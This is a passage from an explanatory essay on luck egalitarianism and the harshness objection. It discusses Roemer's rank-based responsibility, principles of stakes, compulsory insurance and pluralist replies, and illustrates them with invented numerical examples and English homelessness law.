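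Roemer then supposed that the median professor has smoked for 8 years and the median steelworker for 30. (The figures are illustrative, and Anderson cites a version with 8 and 25.) Half of each type has smoked for less time than its median member, so he treated the two medians as equally responsible. If society pays all the medical costs when the median professor gets lung cancer, it should do the same for the median steelworker. It should also treat a professor at the 80th centile of her type like a steelworker at the 80th centile of his. Within each type, people who smoked less get more favourable treatment.

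The comparison by rank matters most when two people have done the same thing. A steelworker and a professor who have each smoked for 20 years would be equally responsible if only the number of years counted. But the steelworker has smoked less than most men like him, and the professor has smoked more than most women like her, so ranking gives him the better claim. Roemer also considered an extreme case in which every 60-year-old steelworker had smoked for 30 years. In that case, he would say that not smoking was never really open to them, although nothing physically stopped them.

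In a 2002 progress report on the theory, Roemer used a numerical example to show why absolute effort is misleading. In it, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 puts a person at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer would say that the disadvantaged person at 1.25 tried very hard and the advantaged person at 1.25 did not.

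The same work states the policy goal exactly. Write v(t, p, φ) for the outcome, such as life expectancy, of people of type t at rank p under policy φ. At each rank, find the type that does worst. The best policy maximises the average of those worst outcomes over all ranks:

maximise over φ: ∫₀¹ minₜ v(t, p, φ) dp

An invented example shows how this approach treats careless people. Each type has two ranks of equal size, and the figures are life expectancies in years.

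| Policy | Professors, careful / careless half | Steelworkers, careful / careless half | Roemer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 / 78 | 76 / 68 | 72 |
| B | 82 / 76 | 79 / 70 | 74.5 |
| C | 82 / 76 | 76 / 72 | 74 |

Steelworkers do worse at both ranks under every policy, so each policy's score is the average of their two figures. Roemer's rule selects B. Someone who looked only at the worst-off group would select C, under which careless steelworkers live two years longer than under B. Roemer described his goal as egalitarian about differences due to circumstances and utilitarian about differences due to effort. A year of a careless steelworker's life counts as much as a year of a careful one's, but the careless get no extra weight for being worst off. This is much milder than the view Anderson attacked, under which the careless have no claim at all.

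### How far the method can be trusted

Roemer treated everything missing from the list of circumstances as effort. He called this assumption conservative in the political sense, because it attributes too much to effort. If a study of wages lists only the parents' social position as a circumstance, differences in natural talent are counted as differences in effort. A person with an unlisted disadvantage therefore appears to have made less effort than she did, and is treated more harshly as a result.

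Longer lists of circumstances reduce the error but need more data. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer gave an example in which five circumstances yield 128 types, or about 8,000 people per type in a population of a million. Swedish registers allow more than a thousand types with meaningful income distributions, but he thought hardly any other countries had data nearly as good. He therefore regarded existing estimates of how much inequality comes from circumstances as lower bounds.

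Roemer's statistical version also fails to separate effort from luck, as he acknowledged. It infers effort from results to avoid measuring it directly, so a person at the 60th centile of income within her type counts as being at the 60th centile of effort. If lightning leaves Ana unable to work, her income falls to the bottom of her type, and she counts as having made very little effort.

Ranking can also magnify small differences. If nearly all steelworkers smoked for between 29 and 31 years, one who smoked for 31 would be near the top centile of his group. So would a professor who smoked for 40 years when most of her colleagues quit before 10. Under Roemer's rule the two are equally irresponsible, though he smoked for almost exactly as long as other steelworkers. In *Effort as Responsibility*, Jenkins argued more broadly that the comparisons within and between types both undermine Roemer's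 claim to be measuring responsible action.

Roemer left each society to write its own list of circumstances, and expected Sweden's to be longer than that of the United States. He called the proposal political, not metaphysical, meaning that it does not try to settle what people really control. He also expected the lists to grow as people learned more. When it emerged that cigarette makers had known nicotine to be addictive, he wanted to add a person's biological susceptibility to addiction. This approach is sensible for a ministry that has to act, but it is a less satisfactory answer to Anderson. A society could abandon the driver in her example simply by keeping its list short, and the driver could not use Roemer's method to object.

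Roemer and Dworkin disagree, even in principle, about what people are responsible for. Roemer imagined a child from a poor home without books who grows up caring little for education and regards this attitude as part of who he is. On Roemer's reading, Dworkin would hold him responsible for the low income that follows, because he identifies with his preferences. Roemer would compensate him, because he had no control over how those preferences formed. Fleurbaey says Bert "freely adopted" a reckless character, and Roemer and Dworkin could disagree about whether real people ever do this.

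### Ben after the excuses

None of these arguments rules out Ben's case. He had the same money and ability as Ana and understood the odds, so they belong to the same type and differ only in what they did. A real Ben would have had a childhood, and Roemer thought that everything a child did or experienced before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, should count as circumstance. But Ben is imaginary, so a critic can give him whatever childhood the luck egalitarian considers fair.

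One way to resist the objection is to deny that anyone is ever responsible. Arneson accepted that if hard determinism is true, meaning that prior causes fix every action and nobody is responsible for any, then equal opportunity for welfare requires the same thing as equality of welfare. Premise 2 would then be false, and luck egalitarians would never abandon anybody. They would also have no reason to prefer opportunity targets to outcome targets, and Ana could not complain about paying for Ben. Roemer thinks that people can be responsible even if every action has a physical cause, and he generally holds them responsible for what they decide calmly and consciously. He opposed a collaborator's proposal to treat brain scans as circumstances in a statistical study, arguing that responsible actions have corresponding brain states too.

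Albertsen and Nielsen call the claim that harsh cases are rare the "empirical strategy", and they set it aside because they were interested in what the objection means in theory. The strategy still has some practical weight, because if nearly every real patient has some excuse, a health ministry that followed luck egalitarian principles might behave much like the one Anderson wants, at least where partial help is enough. But a principle that gives the right result only because people are less than fully competent is an odd basis for saying the driver should live, since better schooling and self-control would weaken his claim to the ambulance.

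Critics should also be careful with the stipulation that Ben was competent. Readers who feel that he deserves a doctor may tacitly doubt it, since competent people rarely gamble away everything. If so, their sympathy supports Arneson's view rather than Anderson's. It is hard to tell by reflection alone whether the sympathy comes from this doubt or from a belief that even a competent gambler is owed help.

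### What people do with losing gamblers

Experiments can come close to the stipulated case, because the experimenter controls the odds and everyone knows them. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) ran what they believed to be the first experiment on fairness views about risk-taking. Their 2010 working paper describes it as a two-stage dictator game, in which one participant alone decides how to divide money. Participants first made risky choices and then divided the resulting earnings. Some had a stake in the division, and others were impartial spectators.

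Many participants considered only the opportunities people had beforehand and left the results alone, which is roughly the starting-gate view, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequalities due to luck and inequalities due to choice. If two people take the same gamble and only one wins, the difference between them is due to luck, but if one gambles and loses while the other plays safe, it also reflects their choices, as with Ben and Ana. Stakeholders and spectators showed the same pattern.

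In a related study, *Luck, Choice and Responsibility* (2015), Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen let spectators redistribute between two people whose incomes depended partly on luck they could control and partly on luck they could not. Some spectators equalised everything and some equalised nothing. Many others compensated a person for uncontrollable bad luck only if she had behaved prudently towards the controllable kind, even though the two kinds of luck were independent. Luck egalitarians would not endorse this rule. If a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet falls ill with an unrelated disease, they would treat him, whereas a person following the spectators' rule might refuse because he rode without a helmet.

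Peter Andre's *Shallow Meritocracy* (2025) bears more directly on Arneson's argument. American participants judged how much money workers deserved for their effort, when unequal circumstances had given some workers less incentive to work hard. Participants nevertheless rewarded advantaged and disadvantaged workers equally for the same effort. Some thought this was fair. Others understood that circumstances shape choices but did not make the correction that Roemer's adjustment for type requires, because they could not know what a worker would have done under equal circumstances.

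These results bear on one version of the harshness objection, that luck egalitarianism conflicts with what most people think. Most participants in *Just Luck* did not believe that fair options make every resulting outcome fair, which supports Anderson. But many also cared whether a loss came from choice, so philosophers did not invent the distinction between choice and luck. The experiments are weaker evidence about rescue, because participants were dividing modest sums of money and nobody stood to lose a home or a life. Someone who would let a gambler lose a small stake might still want him to get emergency care.

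Even a perfect survey would not show that justice requires the help (premise 4), because popular judgements can be wrong. Anyone who accepts Arneson's account of willpower will think that Andre's participants were mistaken. Roemer, however, lets each society decide what counts as a circumstance, so on his theory popular opinion helps determine what justice requires there. If most Americans would count almost nothing as a circumstance, his method would give their poorest smokers very little relief.

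### A fault test in use: intentional homelessness

English housing law makes some help depend on fault. Under Part 7 of the Housing Act 1996, a person is intentionally homeless if she lost her home because of something she deliberately did or failed to do, and the home was available to her and reasonable for her to go on living in. An act does not count as deliberate if she did it in good faith, unaware of a relevant fact. Council officials therefore have to establish what she did, whether it caused the loss, what she knew and whether she could reasonably have stayed.

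The government's guidance to councils includes several of the excuses discussed above. Officials should not generally count rent arrears against applicants if the arrears arose from financial difficulties beyond their control. They should not generally count acts against people who cannot manage their affairs because of age, mental illness or disability, or count imprudence or lack of foresight against applicants who acted in good faith. They should, however, count wilful and persistent refusal to pay rent.

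Since the Homelessness Reduction Act 2017, councils must take reasonable steps, normally for 56 days, to help eligible homeless people find somewhere to live, whether or not they are at fault. After that, the council ordinarily houses applicants in "priority need", such as families with children, until they have a settled home. If it finds that they became homeless intentionally, it gives them only advice and temporary accommodation for long enough to have a reasonable chance of finding their own. Ben might never reach this stage, because a single adult usually has no priority need unless something such as serious illness makes him especially vulnerable.

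*Samuels v Birmingham City Council*, a 2019 UK Supreme Court decision, shows what the inquiry can involve. Terryann Samuels lived on benefits with her four children and fell behind with the rent on a private house, which she left in 2011. Her housing benefit was about £150 a month less than the rent. A council officer reviewed her household spending, thought it was flexible enough to cover the gap, and upheld the finding that she was intentionally homeless. The Supreme Court allowed her appeal. It held that the officer should have asked what her reasonable living expenses were, taking account of the children's needs, and noted that benefits are not generally designed to leave a surplus above subsistence.

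Anderson had predicted this kind of trouble, using the example of a man who took up smoking as a soldier and later developed lung cancer. To decide whether he deserves public treatment, officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted more strongly, given the pressure from his peers, the relief that smoking gave him in combat and his later chances to stop. She called such judgements "grossly intrusive". Following the economist F. A. Hayek, she added that people who need the benefit must then live by other people's views of how they should have used their opportunities, and that they have an incentive to present themselves as helpless. According to a Stanford summary, Jonathan Wolff argued in 1998 that applying such a theory to existing society would require "shameful revelations" and damage people's self-respect. Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* denies that the charge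 of intrusive and stigmatising judgements describes the view accurately.

The Samuels case supports Anderson's claim that fault tests are intrusive, since an official was deciding whether a mother spent too much on her household. But other tests are intrusive too. A means test requires people to disclose their spending and savings, and an applicant may have to prove that she is mentally ill to establish a priority need. A fault test adds the verdict that the applicant should have managed better.

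Luck egalitarians can make their view less harsh by recognising more excuses, but if they apply it case by case, they will have to pry further into people's lives. Officials could deny help to everyone with rent arrears just by checking the rent book, but they would have to investigate people's foresight and mental health if the rule excused those who lacked either. Arneson's standard would require even more investigation, since it depends on how much willpower a person was born with. Anderson also objected to the message Roemer's types would convey, since the state would be holding different classes of citizens to different standards of responsible behaviour.

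Roemer answered the privacy complaint with an imaginary health ministry. In his example, the rich get cancer, the poor get cancer and tuberculosis, and the ministry wants both groups to live equally long. It can choose how much to spend on each disease and give all patients with the same disease and severity the same treatment. Doctors do not need to ask patients how they lived, and the ministry can learn what it needs from a small random sample of them.

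This largely meets the complaint, but it has a drawback. The ministry no longer holds any individual patient responsible, because a lifelong smoker and a lifelong abstainer with the same tumour get the same care. That also removes the harshness, at least inside the hospital. Roemer accepted that a society might decide it needed private information, and his smoking proposal does need it, since somebody has to establish how many years each patient smoked.

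## How much should a bad choice cost?

Suppose that no excuse works for Bert, and he is fully responsible for riding without a helmet. Society could still let him die, treat him and send him the bill, treat him and fine him, or treat him with money from a tax on motorcycles. Bert would bear some cost of his choice under each of these rules, so his responsibility does not settle which one to adopt. Premise 3 is that an opportunity-based target gives no claim to help to people who had fair options and lost. This assumes that the cost of a choice is whatever happens to follow from it.

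Olsaretti challenged this assumption in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009). She argued that every theory of justice needs a principle of stakes, because its judgements of responsibility will otherwise be arbitrary or indeterminate. In *When Is Inequality Fair?* (2018), Elford explains this using T. M. Scanlon's distinction between two kinds of responsibility. A person is attributively responsible for a choice when it is really hers, and substantively responsible for a burden when she ought to bear it. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unfair unless they have the right connection to people's own choices. This makes choice necessary for a fair inequality but leaves open how large an inequality a given choice can justify.

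Olsaretti thought that a principle of stakes states what responsibility itself requires. If so, a society that pays for Bert's operation need not be putting mercy ahead of responsibility, because he may never have been responsible for more than part of the bill. A critic who shows that one principle of stakes is too harsh refutes only that principle, and luck egalitarians can look for another.

### What the market yields

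On the simplest principle, people bear whatever consequences their choices have in the world as it is. Brouwer and Kloeg call this contextualism and place Rakowski close to it. Their test case is Agnes, who hurts herself while rescuing a neighbour from a burning house. If she chose not to buy health insurance, she pays for all her treatment, however much it costs.

Olsaretti thought that luck egalitarians had tacitly relied on a more careful version of their view, in which people bear the actual consequences of their choices provided that everyone has as much freedom as possible and equal opportunity. She objected that this version sets no limit on the rights a person can lose by choosing badly. In Elford's example, someone leaves a car unattended with the key in the ignition, a thief takes it, and the only way home is a lift from a passer-by who demands a huge sum. Carelessness about a key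 hardly seems to make the owner liable for the theft, let alone the extortion. Similarly, two riders who crash in the same way may face medical bills of 10,000 and 50,000 because their local hospitals charge different prices, though neither rider was more careless.

### Proportion to the fault

A natural correction is the desert-based principle that Brouwer and Kloeg describe, on which people bear only the consequences of their choices that they deserve. Agnes would probably deserve to have her medical costs repaid, and the driver who made the illegal turn might deserve a fine. Olsaretti doubted that desert could serve as a principle of stakes, but *Can Desert Solve the Problem of Stakes?* (2018) defends a simple desert-based account against her argument.

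The driver would do better under this principle than in Anderson's roadside case. But suppose a second driver makes the same illegal turn, hits nothing and goes home. The two are equally at fault, so they deserve to bear the same cost, which means society must either cover nearly all of the first driver's losses or charge the second driver too. It is also hard to say how much a person deserves to lose for a foolish bet. Courts have tariffs for offences, but Ben committed none and wronged nobody when he gambled. Officials who tried to set a sum would be making just the kind of moralising judgement that Anderson objected to.

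### The expected cost of the risk

Suppose a thousand riders each run a 1 per cent risk of an injury that costs 50,000. About ten of them will be injured. Under market stakes, each of those ten bears 50,000 and the other 990 bear nothing, although all thousand made the same choice and ran the same risk. If the riders pool the risk instead, they split the total of 500,000 and each pays 500, the average cost of riding, whether or not they are injured.

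Pooling can still take account of how people behave. Suppose half the riders wear helmets and face a 0.5 per cent risk of injury, while the other half ride without them and face a 1.5 per cent risk. There will still be about ten injuries, but the expected cost is now 250 for a rider with a helmet and 750 for one without.

In *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, Knight (2021) defends a principle of this kind. He defines option luck as the outcome of a choice minus its expected outcome. An injured rider has lost 50,000 on a choice with an expected cost of 500, so the other 49,500 is bad luck. All-luck egalitarianism cancels this luck as well as brute luck, which leaves each person with the expected value of her choice.

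Knight's main argument starts from a gamble that nobody has reason to refuse. A person can take 100 units of advantage for certain, or enter a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of 100 and a 95 per cent chance of 200. Lucky and Unlucky both enter the lottery, and Lucky gets 200 while Unlucky gets 100. Because Unlucky could have declined, most luck egalitarians would not compensate her. Dworkin argued for correcting brute luck on the grounds that the gap does not arise from one person taking a risk that the other refused, and that neither person needs the risk to live the life she prefers. Knight points out that both grounds also apply to Lucky and Unlucky. He adds that it would be arbitrary to make an exception only for gambles that cannot leave a person worse off, because raising the certain sum from 100 to 100.01 would cancel Unlucky's entire claim.

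Knight's principle treats two people who lose their homes very differently. Stephanie buys blue-chip shares, which carries a 1 per cent chance of leaving her homeless, and they collapse the next day. Fiona douses her house in flammable liquid and sets fire to it, with a 99 per cent chance of the same result. If each house is worth 200,000, cancelling luck gives Stephanie 198,000 and Fiona 2,000. So the principle removes the harshness for people whose choices turned out much worse than the odds suggested, as Bert's may have done, but it does little for Fiona, whose loss was predictable. Knight thinks that a plausible egalitarian will value other things besides equality, and any substantial help for Fiona would have to be justified by those values.

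If Ben bet his 100,000 against another player on the toss of a fair coin, the expected value of his choice was 100,000, so he gets all of it back from the winner. Arneson thought it obvious that society has no reason to undo such a bet. Dworkin argued that undoing bets would deprive both winners and losers of a life they prefer, since it is fair that anyone who wants a chance to win also risks losing. Knight replies that the intuition behind these objections is not egalitarian. Utilitarians, for example, have good reason to let people take risks, because risk-taking gives pleasure and encourages enterprise.

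That may explain the intuition, but it does not make refunding Ben look any better. He and his opponent wanted to play for real money, and a refund cancels the game they agreed to. Pooling seems much more suitable for the riders, since hardly anyone rides in order to risk a head injury. Knight considers a view that would cancel luck only for people who would prefer a gamble's expected value to the gamble itself. He rejects it partly because a tiny increase in the prize could make a reluctant gambler willing, and he would then get no compensation instead of full compensation.

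A pool also depends on people paying in. If 400 of the thousand riders refuse, and everyone who is hurt still gets treatment, the remaining 600 pay about 833 each. If the scheme excludes the refusers, about four of them will each face a bill of 50,000 alone, and the harshness objection applies again. Refusing to pay does not change the expected cost of riding, so under Knight's principle a refuser who crashes can claim as much as anyone else, and a refuser who stays unhurt still owes 500. The principle leaves open whether the state may take the 500 by force, and whether a rider who dodged the charge for years keeps his full claim when he crashes.

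A related problem arises in bad years, when there is too little money to give everyone the expected value of their choices. Knight then reduces each person's entitlement by the same percentage. If 14 riders have accidents instead of 10, the shortfall is 200,000. Applying the rule to the whole society makes people who never ride cover part of the shortfall.

### What people would have insured against

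Dworkin's hypothetical insurance is another way to set the cost. He designed it for disabilities and low earning power, but we can also ask how much cover the riders would have bought if they had started with equal resources. Suppose they would have insured 40,000 of the 50,000 loss. The premium is then 400, so an injured rider bears that plus the uninsured 10,000, or 10,400 in all.

Anderson found several faults with this test. People might not insure against a severe but extremely rare disability, so those who have it would get nothing. A blind person who dislikes risk could receive help that a blind person who enjoys risk does not, because only the first would have bought the policy. Everyone else could have to pay for plastic surgery for a vain person who hates having a hooked nose. Attitudes to risk matter most for the harshness objection. Bert likes the wind in his hair and would perhaps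 have bought very little cover, so a test based on his own tastes would again leave him without the help he needs. Using the choices of an average buyer would protect him, but he would then pay for a policy he would never have chosen.

The table applies each principle to the thousand riders. The penalty of 300 is an invented figure for what their carelessness deserves.

| Principle of stakes | Cost to each injured rider | Cost to each unhurt rider | Left for other people to pay |
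|---|---|---|---|
| Market outcome, no insurance | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportion to the fault | 300 | 300 | 200,000 |
| Expected cost | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Hypothetical insurance for 40,000 | 10,400 | 400 | 0 |

### Which options come with a cushion

The political theorist Zofia Stemplowska used this variety to answer the harshness objection. She argued that critics take luck egalitarians to believe that a disadvantage is just whenever a person could have avoided it and everyone had equal opportunities, whatever those opportunities contained. In her view, luck egalitarianism also needs an opportunity principle that specifies which options, if any, society should cushion against loss. The most plausible version protects some options, so luck egalitarians can reject some of the harsh conclusions that critics attribute to them.

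Making people's options equal does not settle which options to protect. One society might take away the right to surgery from anyone who rides without a helmet, while another charges such riders 750 and lets them keep that right. Within each society, everyone has the same options. A luck egalitarian can therefore resist premise 3 by calling only the second society's options fair.

As Elford describes it, Stemplowska chooses between such rules by balancing people's interests. She compares a scheme that repairs every car for free with one that repairs only cars whose owners have maintained them. The generous scheme is right if people's interest in being able to neglect their cars without losing free repairs outweighs their interest in keeping the money it would cost. Bert's interest in surviving one careless morning seems much stronger than other people's interest in keeping a few hundred each.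 Ben's interest in being able to gamble away 100,000 and get it back is weak, but his interest in seeing a doctor at 30 is strong. On this reasoning he gets the doctor but not the money, which is close to what Anderson would give him.

Elford doubts that a balance of interests can show that the remaining inequalities are fair. He gives the example of a dictator whom people have reason to admire only because admiring him would save innocent lives. That reason does not make the dictator admirable. Similarly, a rule may have good effects without making the resulting inequality fair. The objection applies most clearly to a consequentialist principle of stakes, which assigns people whatever burdens would produce the best results. If people became too timid to start businesses, the principle might call for lighter penalties for risk-taking, but it is hard to see why other people's timidity would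 change what is fair to someone who had already taken a risk and lost.

Elford takes the challenge from Cohen's late work. Cohen imagined two people with equal wealth who bet half of it on a coin toss, leaving one with 150,000 and the other with 50,000. The loser has no complaint against anyone, and Cohen called the result legitimate, but he still thought it unfair. Miller notes that this is a problem for luck egalitarians, who want to call such results just. Anyone who shares Cohen's doubt has less reason to think that a heavy loss is fair merely because the loser chose the risk.

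Elford still gives responsibility some weight. In another of Stemplowska's cases, two men lose their homes in separate fires, one because of a faulty cooker and the other because he left a candle burning near some curtains. Only one flat is available. Elford thinks the man with the faulty cooker has a basic claim of fairness to be considered first, even if the best general policy is to house everyone regardless of fault. Giving him priority is compatible with providing a cushion for careless people.

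### Must compulsory insurance be paternalistic?

A voluntary scheme may fail to raise the money for cushions. In the pool with two kinds of rider, a flat charge of 500 is a bad deal for helmet wearers, whose risk costs only 250. If they leave, the charge for everyone else rises to 750. *Justifying Health Insurance* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) explains that low-risk and rich people would leave social insurance if they could get the same cover through a market, so it works only when everyone has to take part.

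Anderson's dilemma between abandonment and paternalism assumes that luck egalitarians can defend such compulsion only as being for people's own good. In *Compulsory Insurance without Paternalism*, Bou-Habib (2006) argues that this assumption is wrong. He describes a trilemma for views about how to address the needs of the imprudent, including libertarian and luck egalitarian views, and suggests that non-paternalistic compulsory insurance escapes it. In Ben's case, for example, every response might look bad. Leaving him without a doctor is harsh, stopping him from gambling for his own sake is paternalistic, and treating him entirely at Ana's expense is unfair to her.

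Compulsion avoids all of these if its purpose is to protect Ana. Other people will have to treat Ben if he falls ill without money, and he can spare them the expense by paying a modest premium while he still has his 100,000. The state may therefore make him pay it, just as it may stop him from imposing other avoidable costs on people, without claiming that he is a poor judge of his own interests. For the same reason, the law can require drivers to insure against injuring others. Faure, writing on the economics of law, gives insolvency as the main argument for compulsory liability insurance. A driver with savings of 5,000 who might cause damage of 50,000 would lose only a tenth of that, so has too little reason to take care. Faure also accepts compulsory insurance for potential victims in some circumstances, such as when their losses fall on others.

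The argument relies on a duty to treat Ben. Someone who denies that duty can let him go without a doctor, and Ana then pays nothing. So this defence of compulsion cannot by itself answer a hard-line luck egalitarian like Rakowski. It helps people who already believe, for whatever reason, that society should rescue the imprudent and want to know who should pay.

Ben might also offer to release everyone from the duty by signing a card at 18 agreeing that nobody need treat him if he cannot pay, and ask to keep the premium. Anderson holds that the duty to provide medical care is unconditional, so his permission does not cancel it. People may refuse treatment when someone offers it, but others may not leave a dying man by the road because he once told them they could. Her position is plausible for emergencies, when the man who signed the card may now be begging for help. It is less obviously right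 for a costly drug that extends life by a few months. If a waiver is valid for such a drug, protecting Ana no longer justifies making Ben insure against its cost.

For the same reason, the argument supports only fairly limited compulsory insurance. It can justify requiring cover for whatever other people would otherwise have to provide, which might include emergency surgery and a basic pension, but not making a well-paid worker save enough to maintain his present standard of living in old age. The state must also subsidize people who cannot afford the premium, such as the parent in Anderson's example who drops insurance to buy food, because otherwise it would punish them for being poor as if they had been imprudent.

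### Charging before or withholding care afterwards

Anderson prefers to collect the cost of a risky activity while people are doing it. She proposes a tax on each pack of cigarettes, high enough to cover smokers' extra medical costs. Suppose one smoker in ten develops a disease that costs 219,000 to treat. The expected cost is 21,900 per smoker, and someone who smokes a pack a day for 30 years buys 10,950 packs, so a tax of 2 per pack covers it. If the state instead collected no tax and refused to pay for treatment, one smoker in ten would face a bill of 219,000 while seriously ill.

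The average smoker pays the same amount under either rule, but only the tax guarantees treatment. Anderson objected that Roemer's proposal could leave smokers without the capabilities they need to function as equals. The tax also requires no inquiry into fault, and it deals with most refusers, since anyone who buys cigarettes legally has already paid. In effect it charges smokers the expected cost of smoking, as Knight's principle would, but Anderson supports it in order to preserve their freedom and equality throughout their lives.

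A smoker might prefer cheap cigarettes and no right to treatment. Anderson replies that what a person wants does not determine what others must provide. She borrows Scanlon's example of a man who would rather have help building a temple to his god than enough to eat. His preference does not give him a stronger claim to help with the temple than to food.

She limits the tax to activities outside productive work, so miners would not pay extra for the dangers of mining, which they took on to meet consumers' demand for coal. Rich people who build holiday homes on a dangerous coast did not take their risk for others, so the state may tax them to cover the extra cost of disaster relief, or forbid them to live there. It may not abandon them after a storm on the grounds that they built at their own risk, but it only has to help them get back on their feet, not replace the house.

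A tax on each pack of cigarettes is crude by luck egalitarian standards. Roemer's steelworker, surrounded by smokers since his youth, pays the same rate as the professor and probably loses a larger share of his income. Taxes also don't work for carelessness that involves no purchase, such as making an illegal turn. The state can add a charge to petrol or motorcycle registration, but a rider who always wears a helmet would pay as much as Bert. The state could instead treat a careless driver first and fine him afterwards, in instalments he can afford. Anderson's argument against withholding care does not rule this out, because the driver would keep his access to treatment whether or not he had paid the fine.

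## Is help for the imprudent owed by justice or by some other value?

A luck egalitarian can support treating a careless driver first and fining him later without thinking that he has a right to this. Premise 4 of the harshness objection is that justice requires society to help people like him and Ben. Many luck egalitarians deny this but still want Ben to see a doctor. They give the **pluralist** reply that luck egalitarianism describes only one part of justice or morality, and that another value requires helping him.

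Suppose Ben's town runs a free clinic, and the council closes it to pay for a swimming pool. If justice required the clinic, the council has wronged Ben, and he can demand that the clinic reopen. If the clinic was a kindness, the council has become less kind, but Ben has no more complaint than anyone who stops receiving gifts. The answer may also matter to Ana, because people are generally more willing to let the state tax her for what justice requires than for charity.

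In *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*, Knight (2015) takes the premise to be that no plausible theory of justice will abandon people to severely harmful outcomes. Hillel Steiner suggested to him that one could reject this premise, since perhaps protecting everyone from terrible outcomes, whatever they have done, is a matter of charity, or not a moral goal at all. Knight thought there could be something in this, but he set it aside because many theorists hold views about basic rights that assume something like the premise. A determined opponent will still want an argument for the premise, beyond the fact that many philosophers accept it.

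### Adding a second value

In his 2005 defence of luck egalitarianism, Knight proposed a public safety net for people who are injured through their own negligence, uninsured and too poor to pay for treatment. In these cases, he wrote, luck egalitarianism "gives way to urgent need". It would still apply in part, since the government could bill negligent patients who can afford to pay, favour prudent patients over negligent ones when both are in need, and stop subsidising people who repeatedly injure themselves through dangerous activities.

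Knight also thought that Anderson had attacked a position nobody held. Even Rakowski allowed in a footnote that there may be sound paternalistic reasons for not letting people go without health and accident insurance. Roemer's smoking proposal divides a medical bill between the patient and the state, and Knight pointed out that it does not consider patients who cannot pay their part. Knight expected Roemer to answer differently if the question were about lives rather than money. This is a weaker defense of luck egalitarianism than of the people who hold it, because a luck egalitarian who rescues Ben for some other reason may still have a principle that would have left him without help.

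The political philosopher Shlomi Segall developed the pluralist reply further in the article "In Solidarity with the Imprudent" and then in his book *Health, Luck, and Justice*, which combines luck egalitarianism with a principle that society must meet basic needs. The two seem certain to conflict in Ben's case, because luck egalitarianism would leave him to bear his loss, while the basic needs principle would require society to get him a doctor.

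Segall avoids the conflict by holding that only inequalities can be unjust. Other luck egalitarians usually object to brute luck whether or not the result is unequal. If a meteorite destroys a hard worker's savings and leaves her no better off than her idle neighbour, most of them would want to restore her lead. Segall's principle, as reported in the review essay *Inequality, Avoidability, and Healthcare* (2011), concerns people who are worse off than others because of outcomes that society could not reasonably expect them to avoid. Treating Ben brings him closer to Ana, and narrowing the gap is not unjust under this principle. Luck egalitarianism therefore neither requires nor forbids the treatment, and whether to treat him depends on the needs principle.

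Knight objects that this gives up much of luck egalitarianism's attraction, since a society could now level down the hard worker to her idle neighbour without doing anything unjust. The objection seems a little quick, because Segall says only that the levelling is not wrong on grounds of equality. As a pluralist, he can still hold that it is wrong for reasons of desert or efficiency. But each such value he relies on leaves a smaller role for luck egalitarianism.

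### Weighing need against fault

In his 2000 reply to Anderson, Arneson gave up equality as the goal. He defended a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and added an adjustment for responsibility. On his view, helping Ben matters more because he is badly off, but less because he is at fault.

A formula makes the two effects visible. It is invented, and other weights would fit the view equally well. Put wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100, and let

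value of a benefit = size of the gain × (100 ÷ recipient's level) × responsibility factor

The factor is 1 for someone who is not at fault and smaller for someone who is. Ana is at 50 and faultless, so a one-unit gain for her is worth 2. The table compares her with Ben when there is money to help only one of them.

| Situation | Value of helping Ben | Value of helping Ana | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
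| Ben is at 10, factor 0.5 | 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 2 | Ben |
| Ben is at 40, factor 0.5 | 1 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 2 | Ana |
| Ben is at 10, factor 0.1 | 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 2 | Ana |
| Ben is at 10, factor 0.5, and the money would do three times as much for Ana | 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Ana |

If the money would do each of them equal good, Ben comes first whenever his level is below 50 times his factor, which is 25 if his factor is 0.5. So Ben comes first when he is desperate, but Ana does when he is only somewhat worse off than she is or has been outrageously reckless. If Ben is at 10, an innocent patient at the same level would come before him, because a unit for her is worth 10 and a unit for him is worth 5. The view therefore fits the judgement that the ambulance should stop for the driver but take the pedestrian first.

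Arneson's view does not guarantee Ben's treatment. In the last row, the result is the same if the three units are split among thirty people at Ana's level, so enough small comforts for people who are doing well can outweigh his treatment. And if the responsibility factor can fall to zero, the worst offenders are owed nothing, as on the hard line. Arneson could stipulate that the factor never falls below, say, 0.3, but then he needs a reason why fault can never cancel a claim based on need. Rakowski and Anderson disagree about whether it can.

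The order of comparison matters as much as the weights. Segall's "luck prioritarian" principle, by his own account as quoted by Knight, ranks people by prudence first and uses the severity of their condition only to break ties. It would treat a careful person with a sprained ankle before Ben, who has pneumonia. Segall conceded that this looks "not only harsh but impractical". Knight adds that even if this kind of prioritarianism did justify public insurance, it would not do so on egalitarian grounds.

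### Which value wins

*Equality, Value Pluralism and Relevance* (2019) raises a general problem for luck egalitarians who say that justice is only one value among others, so we should not necessarily do what it recommends. It argues that political philosophy should aim to guide action, and that a theory of one value gives little political guidance when several values conflict. A health minister who learns that Ben is owed nothing on grounds of equality and everything on grounds of humanity still does not know whether to pay for his doctor.

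One rule is to satisfy the second value completely before applying luck egalitarianism. The philosopher Paula Casal has defended a view of this kind, in which a guaranteed minimum comes first. In an example from Knight, 100 units is enough, and people's choices have left half the population with 200 each and the other half with 99.9. Under this rule, it would be better if everyone had exactly 100. Half the people would each give up 100 units they had earned so that the others could each gain an unearned tenth of a unit. Knight also compares two distributions among three people, one of 300, 100 and 100 and the other of 200, 200 and 99.9. The rule ranks the first higher, although it is much less equal.

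Knight explains the fault by returning to Fleurbaey, who had said that what matters in Bert's case is partly how much he stands to lose. A rule that always puts the minimum first ignores the size of the loss, so it requires spending as much to prevent a trivial shortfall as to prevent a death. Knight thinks Segall's view has the same defect. Segall does not rank needs above equality, but his version of equality gives no reason for or against helping Ben, so nothing weighs against the needs principle, however expensive Ben is to treat.

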